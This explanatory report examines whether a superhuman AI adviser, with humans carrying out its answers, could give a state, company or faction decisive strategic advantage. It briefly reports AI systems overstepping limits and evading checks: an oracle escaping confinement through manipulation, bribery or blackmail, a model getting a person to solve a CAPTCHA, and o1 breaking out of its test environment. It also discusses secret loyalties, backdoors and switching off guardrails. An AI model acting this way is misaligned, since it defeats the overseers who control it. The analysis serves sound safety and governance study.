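# Whether superhuman advice, carried out only by humans, is enough for a decisive strategic advantage

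## What the question means

A superhuman adviser is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers questions better than any person or group of people and takes no other action. Suppose one government has the only one. Its defence minister asks how to find a rival's missile submarines, and within an hour the adviser provides a design and parts list for a sensor network. The ministry still has to believe the design, the treasury has to pay for it, firms have to make the parts, and the navy has to lay the sensors on the seabed and learn to read them, all while the rival's spies try to find out what is going on. No one yet knows whether a government in that position could use the adviser's answers to dominate every other state, or whether a company or a political faction could do the same.

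Any such holder is an advice-only actor, meaning that it has a superhuman adviser but acts only through human beings and ordinary tools. Ordinary tools include lathes, spreadsheets and factory robots that repeat a programmed motion, but not autonomous agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions without a person approving each one. An agent given the submarine problem would order the parts, charter the ships and correct the design when the first sensors flooded. The adviser can supply instructions for all of this, but people have to carry them out and report the flooding before it can advise on a correction.

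### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The literature often calls a question-answering system of this kind an oracle. The term is part of a classification in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014) summarises the classification for a reading group. An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a very narrow example. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly in pursuit of distant objectives. A tool is software without aims of its own. The oracle and tool categories overlap, because an oracle could be either a tool or a goal-directed agent that can act only by answering.

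Grace arranges the types by how far a system acts on a set of preferences and by how much say humans keep in what it does. Grace observes that checking on a machine once a day would probably slow it little, whereas a person who had to understand its every decision could slow it a great deal. An advice-only actor avoids some of this delay because nobody needs to supervise the adviser's thinking, but it loses time at every step after the answer arrives. Bostrom held that each type can more or less imitate the others. An adviser might well write the plans for an agent, but an actor that builds and runs the agent is no longer an advice-only actor.

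### Decisive and reversible advantages

The usual definition of a decisive strategic advantage also comes from Bostrom's book. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". The holder of such an advantage would be powerful enough to dominate all its rivals, even if they combined.

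The requirement that an actor be able to dominate all the others combined rules out many impressive victories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if advanced AI gives its owner less than a decisive strategic advantage, the owner cannot dominate the other states, at least jointly, and they may catch up in time. A government whose sensors can find one rival's submarines has a large advantage, and might use it to win a war or extort a treaty. But if three other states together can still threaten that government, or if the rival can build quieter submarines within a few years, the advantage is reversible.

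The standard also changes over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough now. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since the holder may also have to be safe from attacks that rivals develop later. For people mainly worried about catastrophe, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An actor could reach that threshold with one sufficiently destructive weapon, even if it couldn't dominate anyone.

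Even a well-documented historical case is hard to classify. Commenters on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an earlier post for the same reading group, argued over the American atomic monopoly that began in 1945. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had been willing to bomb Soviet cities immediately and keep replenishing its stock of bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that a small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard to dominate the world, even if the country could have done so. The commenters disagreed about what the Soviet Union would have done next, which the historical record cannot settle.

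"An actor with a superhuman adviser" also covers cases with very different prospects because actors start at different sizes. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. A thousandfold rise in productivity would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousandfold rise would give it a modest fraction of world output. Another participant thought this standard too demanding, because a project that overcame the armies of the northern hemisphere would not need to outproduce half the economy. On either view, a large state needs a far smaller productivity gain than a company does, because it begins with an army, a tax base and diplomats.

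### What the hypothetical case assumes

This report first assumes that the adviser gives its holder honest and correct answers. Much of the writing on oracles starts from the opposite premise. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, model the oracle as an agent that aims to escape its confinement, and they list social manipulation, bribery and blackmail among the means it might use, all through the content of its answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Grace's post, imagined an AI that acts as "strategic advisor" to one faction in a third world war and is somehow in charge when the war ends. Such dangers may well be more urgent, but they concern whether the holder would keep control of its adviser. This report assumes honesty in order to set them aside and examine what good advice could do by itself.

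An answer can change the thing it describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a small neural network that they trained to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the prediction. If investors and consumers saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 without a public prediction earned 7.8 when the network publicly predicted 6. The only prediction that would have come true after people read it is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. When an adviser's answers shape policy, "correct" therefore has to mean correct given that the holder reads the answer and acts on it.

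Assuming that the adviser is honest does not mean assuming that it knows everything. If the minister asks when a rival's government will fall, an honest adviser may have nothing better to offer than a probability. Every subject has some forecast horizon, the time beyond which a forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. Where a superhuman adviser's horizon would lie is a question of fact, which the assumption of honesty does not settle.

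The holder also has the adviser to itself. Its lead is the time until a rival has an adviser of similar quality. Until then, rivals have ordinary AI, and in some versions of the case they also have autonomous agents, which reason less well than the adviser but can act without waiting for people to decide.

### Five links from answer to power

For the advice to help, somebody must first ask the right question. A minister might ask about submarines when the rival's real weakness is its debt. The answer must also be usable. Even a flawless design is useless if it requires an alloy that no foundry can make or mathematics that no engineer on the project can follow.

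After that, the government must decide whether to act on the advice, with money and perhaps lives at stake. This is easier when the advice is checkable, meaning that people can test with little effort whether it is correct before they depend on it. Engineers can try a sensor in a tank, for example, but they have no comparable test for advice that a rival will back down in a crisis.

The next step is execution, in which people turn an answer into a result by staffing, building, testing and persuading. The conversion time is the time from receiving the answer to having a working capability based on it. If it is longer than the lead, a rival will have its own adviser before the first project is finished. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' version of this point, that even the most brilliant ideas must still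 go through procurement and production.

Finally, the capability must survive other actors' responses to it. Some analysts fear that AI could locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. As a counterargument, Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other writers expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

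If each of these five links independently has an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵), so an actor likely to succeed at each step would still fail about two times in three. The chain's chance rises to 59% if each link has a 90% chance of holding, and falls to 17% if each has a 70% chance. For the chain to have an 80% chance, each link would need about a 96% chance.

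The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky applied this sort of calculation to American federal programmes, and it made the success of any programme look like a paradox. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) re-examined their model and argued that the supposed proof depended on the model's assumptions and computations, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case of how governments carry out policy. The 0.8 above has no empirical basis either, since it is a round number chosen for the example.

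Assuming that the links are independent is the more serious fault, because the adviser can help with each weak link too. The minister can ask it which questions to ask. Engineers can request a design that uses only alloys they can buy, along with a cheap way to test it, and the navy can ask how to train its crews or what the rival will probably try next. If this help raised the probability of success at each of the first four links to 0.95 but did nothing about the rival's response, the whole chain would succeed 65% of the time. Two independent attempts at each of the first four links, without this help, would give a similar figure, 68%, although second attempts lengthen the conversion time.

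Advice can only do so much to strengthen a weak link, because it has to pass along the same chain. Somebody must still request, understand and decide to follow advice on winning over a suspicious general staff, and a cabinet that distrusts the adviser about sensors will probably distrust it about generals. Strengthening one link can also weaken another. A bold plan may promise more power than a cautious one and, for that reason, be harder to check and more alarming to rivals who learn of it.

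If five links each hold 80% of the time, the whole chain could hold anywhere from 0 to 80% of the time, depending on how the failures overlap. It holds 80% of the time if all the links fail in the same fifth of cases, and never holds if each link fails in a different fifth. Without some knowledge of how the links depend on one another, the 33% is only one possible value in that range.

### Why the evidence is indirect

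Nobody has observed the whole chain from superhuman advice to a decisive strategic advantage, because no state, company or faction has ever had sole use of a superhuman adviser. Expert opinion is no substitute, because it is divided and consists of forecasts about machines that do not exist. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into the views of those who expect the first owner of superintelligence to dominate everyone else, those who expect humanity to lose control of it, and those who expect AI to take over many human tasks without letting one power prevail over all others. The case for dominance, as the paper describes it, also relies on automated industries, swarms of autonomous drones and AI systems that conduct their own research, none of which an actor limited to advice would have.

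The remaining evidence concerns separate parts of the chain. Theoretical arguments and the records of forecasting contests are evidence about how good the advice could be. The history of weapons programmes is evidence about how well people can carry out a plan, although humans also produced the designs. Experiments can compare people who receive expert advice with people who do not, but the advisers are at most superhuman in one narrow game, or merely well informed, and the participants are not seeking a decisive strategic advantage. Organisations that already consult AI face real stakes, but their systems are less capable than the hypothetical adviser, and competitors can often buy them too. Statistical work on detection examines whether outsiders could infer a hidden adviser from an actor's run of successes, which affects how soon they would respond.

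## Arguments that answers alone could bring dominance

The argument that advice alone could bring dominance comes largely from people who were worried about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) held that the first group to have an oracle would gain immense power and could use it to stop rivals from copying the system. Bostrom repeated the point in his 2014 book, writing that even an oracle that works exactly as intended could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage.

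1. What keeps an actor from dominating its rivals is mainly a shortage of good answers (designs, plans, judgements about other people) rather than of hands, money or materials.
2. A superhuman adviser supplies those answers, and rivals have nothing comparable.
3. The actor can find enough people and equipment to carry out at least one decisive project.
4. It can finish that project before a rival has a similar adviser, or it can use early answers to hold rivals back until it does.
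5. Rivals who lack such an adviser cannot devise a counter in time.
6. The actor can therefore dominate all its rivals, even if they combine.

Holding rivals back can turn a lead that is too short into one that is long enough. Suppose a state has a lead of 18 months but its decisive project takes 48, which is too long to succeed. Now suppose the adviser also suggests buying up the output of the few factories that make a vital chip component. If this takes a year to arrange and sets every rival back by three years, the lead grows to 54 months, and the decisive project finishes with six months to spare. The two projects have to run at the same time, because one after the other they would take 60 months, longer than the lead.

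Rivals can also interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states in a race to consider sabotage and even physical attack, either of which could halt work at a data centre almost at once. They also say that, with current levels of cybersecurity, nobody can prevent a state from stealing a model. Theft is especially damaging to an advice-only actor, because its lead comes entirely from being the only one with the adviser. The adviser can explain how to prevent theft, but guards and technicians have to follow its instructions every day.

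### From intelligence to power

Bostrom argues that good answers are what actors lack, mainly by comparing species. Human brains have slightly more faculties than those of other animals, which lets knowledge build up over generations, and humans dominate the planet as a result. A far larger step in intelligence should therefore bring far more power. *Superintelligence 8*, another post from Grace's reading group, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who disagrees. He points out that a much larger increase in brain size earlier in evolution had no such effect, and suggests that the machine may stand to people as an elephant stands to a mouse.

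A participant in the same discussion doubted that human power came from general intelligence and thought the ability to pass on knowledge might explain it better. This supports the case for the advice-only actor, because an adviser can pass usable knowledge to many people at once. But learning takes time. Another participant observed that children now need years to gain enough knowledge and technique to become full members of society, and an engineer given a design from an unfamiliar science would have some of the same trouble.

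### Six superpowers in human hands

Bostrom lists six skills that would matter to a machine trying to take over the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Each counts as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capability of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom had in mind a machine acting for itself. If only humans carry out the machine's advice, their strength depends on what they and the machine can do together, which may fall well short of a superpower even when the machine's own skill is far beyond anyone's.

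As a rough estimate, if finding answers takes up a share f of a project's time, and the adviser cuts that time to zero while the rest stays the same, the project runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. A project that spends half its time finding answers would run twice as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can replace researchers to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, at least a tenfold acceleration. By this formula, a project would have to spend nine-tenths of its time finding answers to speed up tenfold on advice alone. The formula underestimates the adviser's effect wherever better answers also shorten the other work, for example by sparing engineers failed prototypes.

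Hacking would still work fairly well if only humans could carry out an AI's advice, because the AI's answer can be a complete attack program that a person then runs. If the program follows fixed steps, it is an ordinary tool rather than an AI acting on its own. But the attacker loses the ability to adapt within seconds once inside a rival's network. When something goes wrong, an operator has to describe the problem and wait for a new script, and the defenders may fix the vulnerability in the meantime.

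Intelligence amplification means using the system to design a better one. Here, too, much of the answer is mathematics and code. In the case for dominance that Amadori and colleagues describe, once AI does the research itself, human experts no longer limit its pace, and any gap between the leader and the others can only grow. An advice-only actor still relies on researchers to set up the experiments and report the results. Suppose a research cycle takes six days of thinking, three of computation and one of human handling. An adviser that eliminated the thinking time would cut the cycle from ten days to four, and an autonomous agent that also eliminated the human handling would cut it to three. In this example, the human work delays the advice-only actor much less than the computation does. The example does not address whether that actor could ask the system to design an agent.

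In technology research, the value of advice depends far more on the field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in fields that can advance mostly through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. With a good enough design, people could in principle build several of the hoped-for weapons that Amadori and colleagues list, including a "fog-of-war machine" that makes battlefield information untrustworthy.

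The boldest claim about technology is that hardly any human help is necessary. Bostrom retells a scenario from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a machine designs proteins that assemble themselves into a crude molecular factory. Commercial laboratories supply the ingredients, one gullible person mixes them, and the crude factory builds better ones. Bostrom concludes that a single accomplice would probably be enough for the preparations. So little human labour is needed because the technology builds itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that cells are proof that some manufacturing of this kind is physically possible, but they expect nanotechnology to arrive late in a period of rapid progress. An actor with a short lead therefore could not count on having it.

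An AI adviser seems naturally suited to strategy. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "super-strategy" in which AI helps its user play adversaries off against one another, exploit loopholes and find compromising information. It could also test thousands of plans against models of the other leaders. AI could provide nearly all of this help through answers alone. However, humans couldn't carry out some of the plans, because they depend on a quick reaction or on many people acting at exactly the right moment. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman also doubt that superhuman long-range planning would add much.

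Social manipulation is harder to carry out through humans alone when it requires many separate conversations. One person can deliver a brilliant speech to millions, and a diplomat can ask the adviser for the right words before each meeting. But a million private conversations, each adjusted to the listener's last reply, would need either a very large staff or a system that talks to people by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect that people who know about persuasive AI may become more stubborn and distrust even good arguments.

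Economic productivity probably suffers most, since much of its value lies in having machines do the work. Trading is an exception, because people can place the orders. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion imagined an AI trader that gathers trillions of dollars for its masters. Another replied that the world would permanently close its stock markets before letting one actor become that dominant. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe other ways to turn an early lead into lasting control, such as securing rare minerals and sites for power stations before others see their importance, or filing patents on an unprecedented scale. Any large company already has the lawyers and buyers to do this. But a patent or mining right abroad holds only while a foreign government honours it, and a government that feared domination would have good reason to stop.

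### Who asks, and how fast they can act

MacAskill and Moorhouse leave open who will have superintelligent assistance. It could be the leaders of a few AI companies, influential groups in one country, or nearly everyone if developers release their systems openly. If only a few people have it, they argue, it may become difficult to hold them to account and to avoid an extreme concentration of power. They also think a group might seize and entrench power with AI of intermediate ability. If so, a group with a superhuman adviser may need it only to finish taking power after starting with weaker AI.

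People with access to superhuman advice may still fail to use it. Officials may face procurement rules or worries about confidential data, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that some leaders would reject correct advice because they disliked it. They observe that governments already choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology. An honest AI adviser might also refuse to help. Its developers could have built it to give advice only towards ends that benefit society, in which case it would not help a faction plan a coup.

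MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the technological change of the last hundred years had happened as it did, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had less time to understand each development and would have made worse decisions. Institutional timetables can also delay decisions. After the final-stage trial results for one COVID-19 vaccine came out in the United States, almost a month passed before a key regulatory meeting. One possible reason was a rule requiring 15 days' public notice.

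Delays from human decisions are a weaker objection to the advice-only actor than they appear. A government can waive a notice period if it wants something badly enough, but it cannot waive the time a metal takes to cool. If the holder's rivals also depend on human decisions, the holder only has to act sooner than they do. It knows what it is building, while they must first find out that something is happening and then agree on what it means. Slow human decisions hurt the holder most when rivals can let machines decide for them.

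### Soldiers, officials and staff who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI would make it easier to seize power, partly because it could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. This is a reason to think it matters a great deal whether AI can act itself or only advise humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that dictators now rely on supporters who can abandon them, and that an army and police force of obedient machines would end that dependence.

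*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three dangers: leaders who replace their staff with loyal AI systems, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to superhuman skill in planning, persuasion, weapons design and cyberattack. Only the third applies to an actor who gets nothing but advice from AI. Even with an excellent plan for taking the capital, the plotters would still need officers to give the orders and troops to obey them.

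A secret plan is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of exposing it within a year, independently of the others. With 20 people, the secret has about an 82% chance of lasting the year. That chance falls to about 37% with 100 people and almost zero with 1,000. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) adds that selfish behaviour is harder to spot in a big organisation and that messages take longer to pass through its layers. Wu thinks an AI system could expand without these problems because its parts share one set of goals. An advice-only actor expands by hiring people, so it still has these problems.

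A defender of the affirmative case can reply that good advice would change these numbers. The adviser might find a plan that needs 20 people instead of the 1,000 that human planners would need, or it might help to choose more willing people. If the chance of exposure per person fell from 1% to 0.1%, a group of 1,000 would be about as safe as a group of 100 had been. The adviser could also divide the work so that most helpers never learn its purpose, since an engineer can build a good sensor without sharing the group's goal.

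The reply is sound but limited, because the adviser can judge people only from the information its holder can supply. The holder also has to approach those people, and anyone who declines will have learned something about the plan. Dividing the work makes mistakes harder to notice, because the people making a part don't know what it is for. It also can't hide the plan's final stage from the people who must threaten or attack other countries.

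Getting people to carry out the advice is far harder for a faction or a company than for an established government. A government already has an army that follows lawful orders, and it can call its project national defence, which its staff may also believe. They are likely to refuse only if the orders turn from defence to conquest. A faction has to win over or deceive its own country's soldiers before it can confront any other country's.

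### Why superintelligence may not be a decisive lead

These arguments assume that an actor with the best answers would be far ahead of its rivals. Wu argues that the first superintelligence need not have a decisive strategic advantage, because dominance depends on the gap between the leader and the rest, and there may be no absolute level of ability at which it begins. Slightly less capable systems might resist the leader, and some competitors may be working in secret, so the leader may not know whom to stop. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that superintelligence will develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt.

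Wu also points to the delay between a breakthrough and the power it brings. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. During such a delay, rivals can draw on the same published science, and they need only enough of the new technology to resist, which Wu holds usually takes less time than achieving dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view, drawing on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on the history of general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is rather unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance.

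Wu is writing about AI systems that compete with one another, and the argument from delay is stronger for an actor that must wait for people to carry out every step. Wu's claim that resisting is quicker than dominating is less convincing. It may hold for many technologies, but Wu doesn't survey cases, and there are counterexamples. MacAskill and Moorhouse say, for example, that a swarm of drones is currently much cheaper to build and operate than to protect against. An actor with a superhuman adviser would presumably ask for weapons that are hard to counter.

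Whether a lead brings dominance also depends on how it changes over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example of accelerating growth, in which an economy has size e^(t²) at time t and the leader is one unit of time further along the same curve. The leader is then e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1) times as large as the follower, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. If growth is exponential, with size e^t, the same head start keeps the leader about 2.7 times as large forever. Wu suggests progress might slow as returns diminish. If strength grew as ln(1 + t), the same head start would put the leader 58% ahead at t = 1 and less than 4% ahead at t = 10.

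An actor that uses AI only for advice probably can't grow as fast as the steepest of these curves. The explosive growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse foresee relies on abundant AI and robot labour, and this actor would have to recruit and train people, which is slower however good its plans are.

### What reasoning alone can settle

Reasoning of this kind can show that being unable to act directly does not rule out dominance. A system that only answers questions could still lead to a weapon, a coup or a monopoly if people carried out the work. Such reasoning can also identify the quantities that matter, such as how much of a project consists of thinking, how many people have to cooperate and how long a project to delay rivals would hold them back, but it cannot supply their values. Bostrom similarly concedes that if we established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no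 idea what it could actually do.

More recent work tends to treat the size of the advantage as unknown. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes it a variable in a model of superpower rivalry, and finds conditions under which a state acting in its own interest would introduce a moratorium on superintelligence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider an American national project to build advanced AI. They list keeping a lead over other countries and converting that lead into a decisive advantage as separate challenges, and they include how to convert it among their open research problems.

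One reply to all such doubts is that a superintelligence would find a way that nobody has thought of. Bostrom says that any scenario people can invent sets only a lower bound on how quickly a superintelligence could succeed, since it would probably have a better plan. A list of obstacles therefore doesn't prove that it would fail. But we also couldn't list every option of a superintelligence that had no adequate plan, so our inability to list them doesn't show that such a plan exists. Even with a better plan, an advice-only actor would still have a limited number of trained people and limited factory space.

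## Asking the adviser to design an autonomous agent

The minister in the submarine example could instead ask the adviser to design a program that would run the whole sensor project on its own. The adviser would still only have answered a question, but its owner could then build an autonomous agent. If that is easy, limiting the adviser to answering questions is a weak restriction.

Bostrom's claim that each type of system can imitate the others supports the same conclusion. *Superintelligence 15* summarises him as saying that the types differ only in how people try to keep control of them, not in their ultimate capabilities, and that whoever can make a good oracle can probably make a generally capable AI too. But comparing ultimate capabilities ignores how long an owner would take to turn answers into a system that acts. This matters a great deal, because an agent that arrives after the owner's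 lead has run out is of little use.

### Two ways to make the conversion

The quicker way is to keep the adviser and replace the person who consults it with an ordinary program. The program sends the adviser a goal and a description of the situation, requests the next step, carries it out, and reports the result with its next request. Engineers call this kind of software scaffolding.

Only a small change separates a tool from an agent, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in a passage quoted in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then displays its calculation for a person to consider, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers who can separate the two steps can always choose the display. But an adviser's owner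 can also replace the display with a command to carry out the action.

The slower way is to ask the adviser to design a new system, which humans then train. This could be worth the delay if the adviser is too slow or expensive to consult at every step, or if the agent has to work out of contact, as an undersea drone would.

The owner may not need to think of either. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes the best use of everything the owner controls, including the AI. If the ministry asks an honest adviser for the fastest way to lay the sensors, the adviser might well recommend being put in charge of the project.

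### From request to working agent

The owner can ask for an agent quickly, but may need a long time to state its goal well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares this task to writing a law without loopholes. The adviser can shorten the task by asking the owner what the agent should do in awkward cases.

Some kinds of adviser would block the request. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose an oracle that can give only very short answers, with five bits as an example of a length its owner might consider safe. A one-megabyte program contains eight million bits, so transmitting it would take 1.6 million such answers. They also warn against joining short answers together unless somebody can verify each one before asking for the next. Restrictions on the questions are easier to remove. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026)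 suggests that a public version of its question-answering system should refuse to say what an agent would do, with a second copy filtering the questions. Such a filter may stop a customer, but an owner who controls the computers can switch it off.

Somebody then has to check the design. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes an "Engineer AI" that would design a device and prove it safe, with conventional software checking the proof. Verifying a proof is easier than finding one, so the adviser would do the slow part and the owner could check its advice. However, the proof would show only that the device meets the owner's definition of safety. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) concede that a definition of harm able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably be enough to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI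 pursue what people intend.

If an agent still needs training, even a flawless reading of its design can't show that it will behave as intended. Training can produce a system that behaves as intended in every test but differently once it is in use. Bengio and colleagues (2025) call this fault goal misgeneralisation. The assumption that the adviser is honest applies to its answers, not to what somebody builds from them. The adviser could estimate the chance of such a fault, but the owner would be relying on an estimate that is hard to check.

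The two routes differ most in how much computing power and data they need. Scaffolding needs little new hardware, since the adviser can keep running on the machines it already uses. A new agent may need a data centre for as long as the training lasts. A state that trained its own adviser probably has one, but a faction that stole a copy probably doesn't. The adviser can write the training code and generate artificial examples, which reduces the need to collect data, but people still have to obtain the machines and electricity.

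The objection that a design is not a trained system is a strong one here, because training takes time. Suppose each training run takes three months and a human team's design has a one-in-four chance of working. The team needs four runs on average, or a year. If the adviser's design has a three-in-four chance, the average falls to one and a third runs, or four months. The adviser saves eight months without making any run shorter. For a team with a six-month lead, that could decide whether the project is worth starting, but even a perfect design would take three months unless it also trained faster.

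Once the agent runs, its owner has to connect it to tools, which for email, bank accounts and ordering systems mostly means writing some code and granting permission. Bengio and colleagues note that a person can now lead an organisation entirely remotely, so a system with internet access can already do a great deal. If the adviser answers in one minute and an official needs nine more to read, approve and carry out each step, they can complete 48 steps in an eight-hour day. A program that carried out every answer at once could complete 1,440 steps in 24 hours, 30 times as many.

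The gain is much smaller if each step takes a week at sea. The agent can charter a ship, but a crew has to sail it, and without capable robots the agent will end up directing people much as the adviser did. Using the agent would save the time officials spend passing on instructions, but physical work such as welding would take just as long.

Correcting faults is the last step and the hardest to speed up, because an agent can do damage before anyone notices. Gwern gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated trading went badly wrong. Firms that trade at high speed can't involve many people in the process, so when something fails, people struggle to understand it and intervene before the losses mount.

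The adviser could help by judging each action before the agent takes it. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch and a separate predictor estimates the consequences. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues analyses a rule of this type, which withholds any output that would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The paper also warns that many acceptable steps could add up to an unacceptable risk. If each of 1,000 actions raised the odds by 1%, and the increases compounded, the odds would grow about 21,000-fold (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰), so a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%. An owner therefore has to test long sequences of actions, and when those actions affect the outside world, the tests can take as long as the actions do.

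### The precedent of language models

Something close to this conversion has already happened. A language model trained only to predict human text has no goals of its own, as Bengio and colleagues explain, but a program can write a goal into its input at every turn. The model then produces text that a person with that goal would probably have written. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the model often behaves like an agent in this setting because it imitates text written by people, who are agents. Gwern thought the idea of a tool acting like an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a text predictor that OpenAI released in 2020, could do this.

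The remaining step was to connect the model's text to something that could act on it. Given internet access, a language model can send emails, query databases and execute code. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, mentions an OpenAI model that worked out how to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it, which is a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. It also describes how o1, a later OpenAI model, broke out of its test environment to fix faulty tests. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that coding agents were already causing harm by making mistakes faster than people could verify the work.

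These developments also bear on a forecast from 2012. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, and Yudkowsky replied that this was not obviously how developers would or should build it. Karnofsky was right about the order, since systems that mainly produced text came first. But developers then began turning them into agents because, according to the supplement, users wanted agents.

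The precedent supports the quicker route, because the scaffolding was ordinary software. But agents' current abilities also depend on developers having trained models to follow instructions and complete tasks. Fornasiere and colleagues list such training alongside scaffolding as a way to give a model goals. Without that training, an owner who put a loop around a text predictor would have had a much worse agent.

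A superhuman adviser might need less of this extra training. By definition it answers "what should I do next?" better than any person, whereas a language model without the training only predicts what a person would have written. But the best answers to separate questions may not add up to a good project. The program has to keep a record of earlier steps and describe the situation accurately to the adviser, which can't correct for a flooded sensor that nobody has reported.

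### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have made a detailed proposal for Scientist AI, a system that would answer questions without acting. One part would generate explanations of how the world works, and another would use them to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. The system would have no preference about what happens and no memory between questions, so the same question would always receive the same answer. A capable enough version would be much like the honest adviser in the hypothetical case.

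Its designers do not expect these features to stop people from turning it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve a goal, and have outside software carry out the answers. Including new observations in each question would supply the missing memory. To prevent this, the designers rely on guardrails built from the same system, security around its use, and laws and treaties. All of these restrain the people who have the system, and a state with its own adviser would have to impose most of them on itself.

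They also want to use Scientist AI to study whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how, partly because such an agent may be necessary for defence against a dangerous one that hostile actors might have made from a non-agentic system. A designer with no goals of its own is better suited to this work, since an untrustworthy agent might hide a back door in the code. They suggest starting with a Scientist AI turned into an agent and surrounded by guardrails. In *Introducing LawZero*, which announces the organisation developing Scientist AI, Bengio also hopes to explore how the system could serve as a foundation for safe agents.

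The more formal 2026 paper derives an upper limit, under certain assumptions, on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It says this guarantee does not rule out using the predictor as part of an agent, and it does not cover the safety of such agents or deliberate misuse by people. So even researchers with strong reasons to want a dependable separation between answering and acting place that separation in the predictor alone, and leave open what people may build around it. Scientist AI is still under development, so none of this shows that a system converted into an agent would work well.

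### How far the owner is bound

An owner who runs an autonomous agent no longer relies only on humans to carry out advice, so its dominance over rivals would not prove that superhuman advice carried out by humans is enough. The conversion argument therefore leaves the original question open, but it affects how much a negative answer could reassure rivals. They might be safe from anything the ministry's staff could build by hand but still have to worry about how soon the ministry would replace its staff with an agent.

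Gwern expects owners to give up the restriction, partly because a trading firm that waits for a person at each decision will lose to a competitor that doesn't. Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. The second argument matters less for an owner whose adviser is already superhuman. Bengio and colleagues describe how a system without goals could pick the most informative experiments for humans to perform. This would provide much of the same benefit, but only as fast as humans could run the experiments.

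The argument from competition is also weaker for a sole owner than for a trading firm. While its lead lasts, a sole owner may prefer a slower project to an agent that it can't fully check. A government that fears losing control of its own agent has a good reason to keep people in charge of each step. It would find this hardest to keep up if its lead were short, or if rivals' weaker agents were already acting faster than its officials.

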